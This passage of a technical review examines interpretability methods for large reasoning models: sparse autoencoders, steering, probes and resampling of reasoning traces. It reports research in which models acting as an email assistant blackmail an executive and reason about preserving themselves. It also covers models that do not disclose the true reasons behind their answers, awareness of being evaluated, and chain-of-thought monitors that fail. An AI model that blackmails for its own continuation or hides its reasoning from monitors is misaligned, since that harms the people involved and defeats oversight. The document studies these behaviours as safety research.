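| Measuring one K3 expert's contribution | Needs redefinition | The normalisation factor must stay fixed |
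| Token-by-token attention maps of distant text in V4 | No counterpart yet | Pooled tokens have no single share of a weight |
| Explaining why V4's indexer selected an entry | No counterpart yet | Attention maps omit the indexer's scores |

Even a method that still runs can give misleading results if it relies on patterns from older models. *mHC interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks* describes an informal study of small models with four residual streams. Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, were still recognisable from their attention maps. But the maps of previous-token heads, which pass on information from the token just before, showed many tokens attending to the same few positions, so the researcher could identify these heads only by removing heads and tracing the effects. So if attention maps from V4 show no previous-token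 heads, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

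## Do sparse autoencoders and steering work on the largest models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the residual stream needs no changes for an MoE model, because its input is one vector per token, with the same number of entries whichever experts ran. Goodfire could therefore use the same basic method on the 671-billion-parameter R1 as researchers use on models a hundred times smaller, well before anyone had a good way to trace individual experts.

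However, an SAE describes only the running total, which by layer 30 already combines about 60 additions. Suppose an expert adds (2, 0) to (1, 1) for one token, and attention makes the same addition for another. Both totals are (3, 1), so the SAE returns identical features. A feature can show that an activation contains some concept, but not which expert added it or whether the router responded to it.

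Researchers can study the experts more directly by training the SAE on an MoE layer's output before it joins the residual stream. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) does this for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer and 3.2 billion tokens of training text. It reports that experts have fine-grained specialities that people can interpret. Because the layer's output is the sum of eight experts' outputs, a researcher also needs the routing record to connect a feature to an expert.

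### Goodfire's SAEs for R1

In 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for the full R1, the first for any model of that size. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that one was trained on a custom set of reasoning data, which the company also published, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Because few researchers can run R1, Goodfire also released databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Some features are active when R1 backtracks, or abandons one line of reasoning and tries another.

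Goodfire then steered R1 with these features. In one example, it amplified a division feature while R1 answered "What is 1024 times 2?", to make the model use the wrong operation. In another, it used an "answer quickly" feature to shorten R1's thinking about the meaning of life. In each example, steering worked only at some of the strengths Goodfire tried. Goodfire also noticed two effects it had not seen in models without reasoning training.

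Goodfire usually steers a model from the first token of its response, but this failed on R1. Steering worked only once R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Near the end of this opening, some tokens had far larger activations than normal, a pattern Goodfire usually sees at the start of a response. The active features also differed markedly across three stages: the prompt and opening, the rest of the reasoning trace, and the final answer.

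Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt, because more than 95% of its English traces begin with "Okay,". Nobody appears to have tested this. One test would be to start R1's trace with a different opening and check whether steering then works from the first token. The large activations might also weaken steering directly. A vector of length 10, added at a right angle, turns an activation of length 100 by about 6 degrees but one of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees. But this can't be the whole explanation, because steering from the first token also covers the tokens after the opening.

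The other effect appeared when Goodfire steered too strongly. In most models, amplifying a feature for dogs makes the output focus more and more on dogs until it becomes incoherent. With some features in R1, the model first returned to its original behaviour, and its output became incoherent only at still higher strengths.

Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly detects that its internal state is disturbed and corrects itself, perhaps because its training rewarded noticing errors in its reasoning. This is also untested, and Goodfire had not studied how often either effect occurs. Routing may also explain the reversal, since a strong steering vector can change which experts run, and the new experts may respond differently to the feature. Steering R1 while keeping its original choice of experts fixed would test this. Steering a dense reasoning model would also help, because if the same reversal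 appeared there, routing could not be the only cause.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or refutation on another reasoning model. The closest evidence is from *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, in which Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) steered a small distilled version of R1 while it generated its responses. They do not mention having to wait for an opening, and steering changed the length of the traces and the accuracy of the answers. This suggests that the timing problem may not affect every reasoning model. However, the distilled model is dense and much smaller than R1, and the study was not looking for either of the original effects.

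### Steering Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire trained an SAE on activations it had recorded from Kimi K2 Thinking, then used it to turn features up or down while the model was writing its reasoning trace. The company considers this important because, in its view, prompting generally changes a model's output without changing the underlying reasoning. This overstates the difference, since every token of a trace depends on the prompt, but steering does let someone intervene partway through a trace without adding text to the model's context.

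Goodfire published demonstrations but no systematic evaluation. Readers can't tell how many features it tried, how often steering had the intended effect, or whether steering made the model's code worse. Goodfire also published no comparison with a steering vector made without an SAE. The demonstrations show that steering with SAE features is possible at this size, but not that it is reliable. A later section covers steering against evaluation awareness in GLM-5, a model of similar scale.

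### Qwen-Scope

The largest public collection of SAEs for MoE models covers much smaller ones. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven models. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, list the following sizes:

| Model | Type | Layers | Entries per activation | Features per SAE | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
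| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Dense | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dense | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 48 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 |
| | | | | 128K | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 40 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 |
| | | | | 128K | 100 |

Both MoE models also have a wider set of SAEs, meant to capture finer distinctions. The 48 wide SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B contain about 26 billion parameters, compared with 30 billion in the model itself. At the same ratio of features to activation dimensions, SAEs for all 61 layers of R1 would need about 400 billion parameters.

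The technical report gives no figures for how well the SAEs rebuild activations, so we can't tell from it whether they work as well on MoE models as on dense ones. Such figures can also be misleading when a few activations are very large. Suppose 99 tokens have activations of length 1 and one has an activation of length 100. An SAE that rebuilds the large one perfectly but misses half of the squared length of the others still accounts for 99.5% of the total squared length. The Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms before training the SAEs, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tested six of the SAEs for the dense Qwen3-8B, notes that the team did not specify the cutoff.

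Deng and colleagues concentrate on practical uses:

| Use | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B | F1 above 0.90 in English, lower in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic |
| Choosing safety training examples | Qwen3-8B | Safety score of 77.75%, against 71.75% with the same number of ordinary examples |
| Preventing unwanted switches into Chinese | Qwen3-1.7B and 8B | Rate fell from 0.81% to 0.22% and from 0.96% to 0.66% |
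| Preventing endless repetition | Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B | Repetition fell faster and further than in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They also used features to estimate how repetitive a benchmark is, by measuring how quickly new questions stop activating new features. Across 17 benchmarks, this estimate agreed well with a direct measure based on model scores (rank correlation 0.85).

The safety score combines two kinds of error, and it improved only because the model needlessly refused fewer requests. Needless refusals fell from 34.5% with ordinary examples to 20.5% with the feature-based ones, while the success rate of harmful requests rose slightly, from 22% to 24%.

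The repetition experiment is the only one in the table that includes an MoE model. Endless repetition rarely occurs during ordinary reinforcement learning, so there are few chances to penalise it. The researchers amplified a repetition feature to produce one deliberately bad answer in each group, giving the training a clear example to penalise. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the six general benchmark scores stayed within one point of their values before reinforcement learning. The sixth score, on a multilingual mathematics test, rose from 76.6% to 82.4%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

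The team had first tried the opposite, steering the model towards better answers for it to learn from. This worked poorly because steering alone could not produce correct answers to problems that need precise multi-step reasoning, and it could make the text less fluent. Steering the model into a fault is easier, and fluency doesn't matter in an answer that the model is supposed to avoid.

The same features were active during endless repetition and harmless repetition, such as copying out a question on request, though the researchers had expected separate features for each. Suppressing these features to stop endless repetition might therefore also make the model worse at repeating text when it should.

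Researchers can download all of these SAEs. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* (2026) page also lets visitors browse the model's layer 31 features, but they can't run the model on new text there.

### Using a base model's SAE on its trained version

For six of the seven models, the Qwen team trained the SAEs on the base version, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or reason at length. In the model card for the wide Qwen3-30B-A3B SAEs, Qwen says that using them on later versions of the model is also reasonable in most situations, but the card includes no measurements to support this.

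*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an outside check on the dense Qwen3-1.7B. The base model's SAE explained only about 50% of the variance in the instruction-trained version's activations. An earlier check had given 82%, but it used activations from the wrong layer. Intervening on the SAE features under study still flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 test cases, so individual features can be useful even when the SAE leaves about half the variance unexplained. The 50% figure alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the later training, because the SAE may also leave much of the variance in the base model's activations unexplained.

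### Reasoning or the vocabulary of reasoning?

Galichin and colleagues searched a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for features involved in reasoning. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19, using a billion tokens, half from conversations and half from reasoning data. The SAE explained 68.5% of the variance in the activations.

To select features, they compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words typical of the traces. Such words express uncertainty ("perhaps"), reflection ("however") or exploration ("alternatively"). They then gave each feature a ReasonScore:

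score = p · H^0.7 − q

Here p is the feature's share of all feature activation from two tokens before each of the ten words to three tokens after it, and q is its share everywhere else. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. It is 0 if the feature responds to only one of them and 1 if it responds to all ten equally. If p is 0.004 and q is 0.001, the feature scores 0.003 when H is 1 and −0.001 when H is 0.

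The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of them tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They tested these 46 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and selected ten for further steering, four of which are shown in the table. Accuracy is based on the majority answer among four attempts, and the last column gives the average length of the reasoning on AIME, a mathematics competition.

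| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

These gains are weaker evidence than they appear. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four more correct answers, and it comes from the best of ten features. Nine of the ten had already raised accuracy on MATH-500, so their later gains on that test are less surprising. But longer reasoning can't explain the result for feature 61104, because it slightly shortened the traces.

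Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the 46 features exist before reasoning training. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, then continued training it on the reasoning model, on reasoning data, or on both, and looked for features with nearly the same directions as the 46. They found none of the 46 in the base model and 4% after adding reasoning data alone. With both the reasoning model and reasoning data, they found 51% or 60%, depending on which they introduced first. If this holds for other models, an SAE trained on a base model could miss the features that matter most in its reasoning version. But the 46 features came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model and reasoning data, so they should match best under those conditions whether or not they are specific to reasoning. Repeating the comparison with 46 unrelated features would show how much of the pattern is specific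 to reasoning.

A feature chosen for being active near "wait" and "perhaps" could simply detect those words. The main test of this possibility is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), which also gives a theoretical reason to expect it. In their model, reasoning adds to an activation both a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and a part that varies with how the same reasoning is expressed. Training penalizes an SAE for every direction it uses, so the SAE tends to keep the cue and drop the rest.

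Suppose the cue has strength 1, and the varied part also has a typical length of 1 but is spread over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. If the penalty reduces every value by 0.2 and sets any smaller than 0.2 to zero, the cue survives at 0.8, while about 95 of the 100 other values become zero. The calculation assumes that no single direction represents reasoning in general, so it shows how SAEs could favour vocabulary but isn't evidence that they do.

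For their experiments, Ma and colleagues used six models, including the distilled R1 with Galichin and colleagues' SAE. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning data, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text and tested them in two steps:

1. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activate a feature into ordinary text. If the feature became significantly more active, they classed it as sensitive to those words.
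2. For up to 20 of the remaining features, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to write text without reasoning that activated the feature. It also paraphrased reasoning that had activated the feature, keeping the meaning but trying to make the activation disappear.

Between 45% and 90% of the features were sensitive to inserted words. For the distilled R1, the share was 77% with one set of reasoning data and 59% with the other. These totals include small effects, and large effects accounted for 46% and 25%. The second step tested 248 features, including 40 from the distilled R1, and none passed.

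This is good evidence that separating reasoning from other text is not enough to identify a reasoning feature, but weaker evidence that no such features exist. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and many features with widely accepted labels might fail the same test. The researchers cut texts into pieces of 64 tokens, too short for most of the reasoning that R1-style models do. They also chose features by a different method from Galichin and colleagues, so they did not test the 46 features directly. As they acknowledge, reasoning could also be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone.

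The paper's own steering experiment is also inconclusive. It amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, a dense Google model, and the abstract describes the changes as minimal. Yet amplifying one feature reduced accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%, and amplifying another reduced it to 20.2%. The features clearly affected the model, but a vector that merely disrupted it could also have lowered its accuracy.

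Goodfire's announcement reports no comparable tests of R1's backtracking features. These features may track the switch away from a line of reasoning, or only the words R1 usually produces when it switches. A simple first check would be to insert those words into ordinary text and see whether the features activate.

### SAEs compared with simple probes

A probe and an SAE feature both multiply an activation by a vector and add a constant, so *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without labels. But training fits a probe to one labelled property and an SAE to whole activations, so even the SAE feature closest to the property may point in a different direction. A feature 40 degrees from the right direction, for example, registers only 77% of a change along that direction and also picks up unrelated changes.

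With enough labelled examples, a simple probe should therefore match or beat a single SAE feature at detecting a known property. Deng and colleagues did not compare their toxicity detector with a probe, so their results don't contradict this. They selected the detector's features using 4,000 labelled examples per language, which could also have trained a probe. The detector kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of those examples, and a user can trace each decision to a specific feature. Those are practical advantages, but showing that they outweigh any loss of accuracy would require comparing the detector with a probe trained on the same 400 examples per language.

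Researchers disagree more about steering. A 2025 conference paper cited in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) claims in its title that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) attributes weak results to the choice of features. Some features mainly respond to the input and others mainly affect the output, and steering needs the second kind. *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Steering performance thus depends heavily on how researchers select features, so a poor result with one selection method doesn't show that the SAE's whole dictionary of features is useless.

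Goodfire published no comparison with probes or simple steering vectors for either R1 or Kimi K2 Thinking. On models this large, recording the activations for an SAE takes hundreds of times as many GPU-hours as running a few existing probes. For a property researchers can already name and label, a probe is the better place to start. An SAE is more useful when they don't yet know what to look for, and they can then train a probe for any property they find.

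## How can a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens be analysed?

Most interpretability methods explain a single forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into scores for the next token. A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 forward passes, and the token sampled after each pass becomes input to every later one.

Suppose that halfway through a problem, a model gives "Wait" a probability of 30% and "So" a probability of 70%. An attribution graph can explain why "Wait" got 30%, but it can't show how the word affected the final answer, because that depends on what the model would have written after each word. Gradients don't help either, because sampling a token is a discrete step. To measure the effect, a researcher has to let the model continue many times from each word and compare the final answers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore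 argue that a single trace is too little evidence for claims about causes, and that researchers should study the whole range of traces a model might write.

### Tokens, sentences or steps

A researcher also has to decide how to divide the trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences, because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps of reasoning. Other groups split the trace at blank lines and call each piece a step.

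The choice of unit affects the results. If a model's chance of reaching its answer rises by 40 percentage points over a ten-sentence paragraph, the paragraph looks decisive, but each sentence adds only four points on average and may look unimportant. Counts of "important steps" are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different units.

### When does a model settle on its answer?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared when a model's answer becomes detectable inside it with when its text makes the answer clear. They studied the full DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

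- A probe read the activations of all tokens so far. It used a learned weighting to pick out the informative ones, because ordinary probes on single tokens did little better than chance.
- For a forced answer, the researchers cut off the trace and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model had committed to, or replied that the text did not yet show one.

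On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. When R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, yet R1 went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe predicted the wrong option until a difference between Python 2 and Python 3 appeared in the trace, and then its prediction switched.

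Boppana's team call text "performative" if it continues to read like deliberation after the model has become confident. To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises by 0.2 (from 80% to 100%) and the monitor's by 0.6 (from 40% to 100%), the difference is 0.4.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
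|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For both models, the difference is larger on the easier questions. On the harder ones, it nearly disappears for R1, but about half of it remains for gpt-oss, so "genuine reasoning on hard questions" describes R1 better than gpt-oss.

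"Performative" may also be too strong. A person who expects the answer to be B can still sincerely check the other options, and the monitor had instructions to wait for a commitment. R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so a probe that extracts the likely correct answer from the question will usually predict R1's choice, even if R1 hasn't settled on it yet. Forced answers are stronger evidence because the model itself produces them.

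Model size had a similar effect to difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the full R1 became accurate quickly. For the distilled versions with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it improved only late in the trace, and for the 1.5-billion version, it started near chance. A small model may have to work through a question that R1 can answer from memory.

The researchers also looked at backtracking, reconsideration and statements of sudden realisation in the traces. Of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, 215 had a probe confidence of at least 90% throughout. These traces had 2.0 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the rest. According to the abstract, these moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but a rate about half as high in the confident traces doesn't support that claim. The moments also didn't reliably come just before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

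The probes are useful for stopping generation early. Stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Other researchers have used probes to predict early in a trace whether the answer will be correct. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how such results can mislead. A probe that detects easy problems will score well across many problems even if it can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. On 192,000 R1 answers, Bulut predicted each attempt's success without using its trace, based only on how often other attempts at the same problem succeeded, and got an AUC of 0.873, where 0.5 is chance. In a reconstruction of an earlier probe study, a probe given the first four tokens scored 0.849 across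 problems but 0.496 when comparing attempts at the same problem. Boppana's probes predict which option the model will choose, so they don't have exactly this flaw, but a baseline given only the question would still show how much the trace improves the prediction.

### Measuring importance by resampling

Resampling measures a sentence's effect by having the model rewrite the trace from that point. Bogdan and Macar's method has four steps:

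1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation begins with a replacement sentence.
2. Cut the trace just after the original sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, drop continuations whose replacement means much the same as the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

If p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a with the original sentence, and p′(a) is the share with a different one, the sentence's importance is

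importance = Σ p′(a) ln( p′(a) / p(a) ), summed over the answers a

The importance is zero when the sentence makes no difference. Suppose 90% of continuations answer 19 and 10% answer 20 with the sentence, but the split is 50–50 without it. The importance is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect trace for each. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each to get 20 bits, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13 the model switches to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, then rises sharply.

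A forced answer measures only what the model could answer at that point, so it misses the importance of this sentence, where the model has decided to do a calculation but hasn't yet computed the result. Across the 20 traces, sentences that calculate had the highest importance when measured by forced answers. Resampling measures where the trace is likely to lead, and by that measure the most important sentences were those that make plans or express uncertainty, including those that backtrack.

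The researchers also tried blocking attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). This method needs far less compute than resampling, but it would have to be changed for DeepSeek-V4 because one of V4's 128-token attention entries would cover about four sentences, which average 29 tokens each in these traces.

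Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tracked the chance of a correct answer through a trace by resampling 128 continuations at each point. That chance rose steadily in only 36% of Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to AIME 2024 competition problems, and 18% included a sharp drop, often where the model followed a promising but mistaken approach. They also point out that a step with no measured effect may still be necessary. If a model always performs a long multiplication correctly, its chance of success is the same before and after, but it can't skip the multiplication.

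The length limit on each continuation can distort the results too. When a trace is cut late, the model has less left to write, so more continuations finish within the limit and the trace appears to have had a breakthrough. Bulut checked this with two small models on 89 problems by comparing each continuation with a fresh start given the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of the 178 model-problem pairs showed a breakthrough that a fresh start couldn't match.

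### What resampling costs

For a trace of 100 sentences, with 100 resamples per sentence and 5,000 tokens per resample, one problem takes

100 × 100 × 5,000 = 50 million tokens.

The distilled R1's traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Each resample generates only the rest of the trace. If the rest is half the trace on average, resampling one trace takes about 30 million tokens, and resampling all 20 takes about 600 million.

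Resampling a very large model takes a lot of compute. Goodfire recorded Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At that speed, the 50 million tokens needed to resample one trace would take an hour to record, and generating them would take longer. Resampling one trace for each of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would take at least 1,584 GPU-hours, more than three times as many as Goodfire's whole recording. Boppana and colleagues thought thorough resampling would take too much compute for models of this size. Macar and colleagues used it on R1-0528, but only for 20 traces from one scenario.

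There are three obvious ways to save, and each loses something:

- Use fewer resamples. With 100 on each side, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 50% is about 7 percentage points. With 25 it is 14, which would hide most effects.
- Resample only at every tenth sentence, then look more closely where the answers change. This takes a tenth of the tokens at first but can miss a rise and fall between two cuts.
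- Resample once from each sentence of many traces and average over similar sentences. Macar's team did this with 500 traces for each version of a résumé. It shows what a type of sentence tends to do, but not what one sentence did in one trace.

### Sentences that come back

If a researcher replaces a sentence, the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. The measured effect will then be small even if the idea is important. Macar and colleagues therefore resample each time the idea returns. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed to remove its idea, and measure importance using only traces in which the idea never returns.

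They tested this on a scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They took 20 traces from each of four models, including R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B, all ending in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, usually within one to four interventions, and removing them barely changed the outcome (importance of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. They conclude that the self-preservation sentences look more like justifications than causes.

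The method itself partly produces the result for planning, because a trace that never mentions a plan to blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whatever the reason. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because selecting traces this way could also have inflated its importance, yet the measured effect was close to zero. But that result covers only what the model writes, and the researchers acknowledge that a motive could still affect the model's activations without appearing in the text.

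The team also inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at the point of insertion had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Experiments with handwritten insertions can therefore understate the influence of a type of thought.

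### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a careful reader could pick out the important steps, which would make resampling unnecessary. They generated 1,800 solutions to mathematics problems with each of three small Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, which turns off the long reasoning trace, and resampled 50 times at every step. They counted a step as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the solution's final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

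Their main example is two similar steps from one solution. The first raises the possibility of an error in setting up the problem, and the model's chance of reaching its final answer stays the same. The later step raises the possibility that the error is in the coordinates of point A. This leads the model to find a sign error, and the chance rises from 52% to 94%.

Only about 2% of the steps in the smallest model's solutions were consequential. The researchers asked other language models to find these steps from the text, and also trained some specifically for the task. In the table, a perfect ranking of the steps would score 1, but the ceiling is lower because the resampling results are noisy.

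| Ranking of steps | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Specially trained models | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Without special training, even the best model scored only one-ninth of the ceiling. Wrong answers may be easier partly because the decisive step is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

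The result is a good reason not to rely on a language model to identify the decisive step. The steps may still be intelligible, but a step's importance depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which the trace doesn't show. The evidence on long reasoning traces is also limited. The team tested thinking mode only on the smallest model and on fewer problems, and excluded solutions of more than 600 steps.

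Du and colleagues also report that 61% of solutions were likely to succeed from the first step with thinking mode, compared with 24% without it. They conclude that the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing. This doesn't follow, because every resample from the first step still includes a full reasoning trace. The higher share shows only that the model reasons more reliably.

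### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

A trace written in ordinary language is hard to check for validity. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses artificial word problems for which a program can check the trace. A typical problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has, given the number of manatees in it and the organs in each manatee. The program checks that every step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right.

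The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones. Different models learned from valid traces, traces with the opening sentences scrambled, traces from other problems, or answers alone.

| Training | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces: accuracy | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
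| First 10% of sentences scrambled: accuracy | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled: accuracy | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Traces from other problems: accuracy | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No traces: accuracy | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Valid traces: correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, even the model trained only on valid traces produced invalid traces for almost a third of its correct answers. Nearly half of these invalid traces had visible faults, and most of those did not follow the required format at all. The rest, about 16% of all correct answers at that length, looked sound on their own but were wrong for the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. The checker rejects such a step even if the wrong quantity happens to equal the right one.

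The scrambled traces show that text can help a model without being a readable argument. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model without traces. Traces from other problems didn't help. The model trained on them solved 82% of problems within the training range, compared with 88% for the model without traces.

These models are thousands of times smaller than R1 and had no reinforcement learning, so the 31.6% isn't an estimate of how often R1's traces are invalid. But R1's training didn't check the steps either, so a correct answer from R1 doesn't prove that its trace is valid.

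### Inserted thoughts and later explanations

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed false thoughts at the start of traces from R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. They used 50 requests for lists that almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein in a list of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. In that case, the inserted thought was an instruction to leave Einstein out, for either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him, and used a language model to judge whether the reply disclosed the inserted reason.

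| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item listed, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item listed, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but the models often gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields, instead of the real one.

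The disclosure figures may be too low. The paper first describes asking the follow-up question only when the model had left the item out, but later describes asking it after all 30,000 responses with an insertion. If it was asked every time, many of the questions to R1 had a false premise, because R1 had listed the item. R1's disclosure rate among real omissions could then be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, though still only 7% for extreme ones. The experiment also tests the model's later explanations rather than its trace, where a monitor could have read the inserted reason.

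A common worry is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would make safety tests misleading. In another experiment, researchers gave eight open-weight models, including R1-0528, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and gpt-oss-120b, 500 questions each on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They added remarks about being evaluated to traces that had none and removed them from traces that had them. As a control, they inserted other comments about the model's own thinking.

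Inserting remarks a third of the way through a trace had almost no effect on the answers, and removing remarks had only a small effect. Answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between traces that naturally contained such remarks and traces that did not. Remarks at the very start had a larger effect, raising the share of noncommittal political answers by 11.3 points. Some differences between models were not visible in the averages. gpt-oss-120b's political answers moved 26 points to the left, while other models became more noncommittal.

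These results make it less likely that the written remark itself changes behaviour. They are weaker evidence about whether the model recognises a test, because it could do so without writing it down. Models often wrote a similar remark again after the researchers removed one, which suggests that removal did not erase whatever prompted it. The insertions were also handwritten, a method that understated effects in Macar's experiments. And the models already rarely behaved badly on the safety and alignment questions, which left little room for improvement.

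Hao's large effects and these small ones are compatible. Hao's insertions came at the start and dictated part of the answer. A general remark in the middle of a trace doesn't point the model to a particular answer, and by then the model may already be committed to one.

### Is a trace informative when the task needs it?

Defenders of reading traces argue that if a problem is too hard to solve in a single forward pass, the model has to write its intermediate results in the text, where a monitor can see them. R1's results on GPQA-Diamond support this, since its internal and written progress matched closely. Du's results also support it, since almost every solution to the hard AIME problems had at least one consequential step, while fewer solutions to easy school problems did.

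However, a trace can be misleading even when the model needs it. The models needed their traces for the word problems with 23 operations, where accuracy was 58% with traces and 18% without, but invalid traces were also most common on these problems. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also reports monitoring failures on traces that the model needed to reach its answer.

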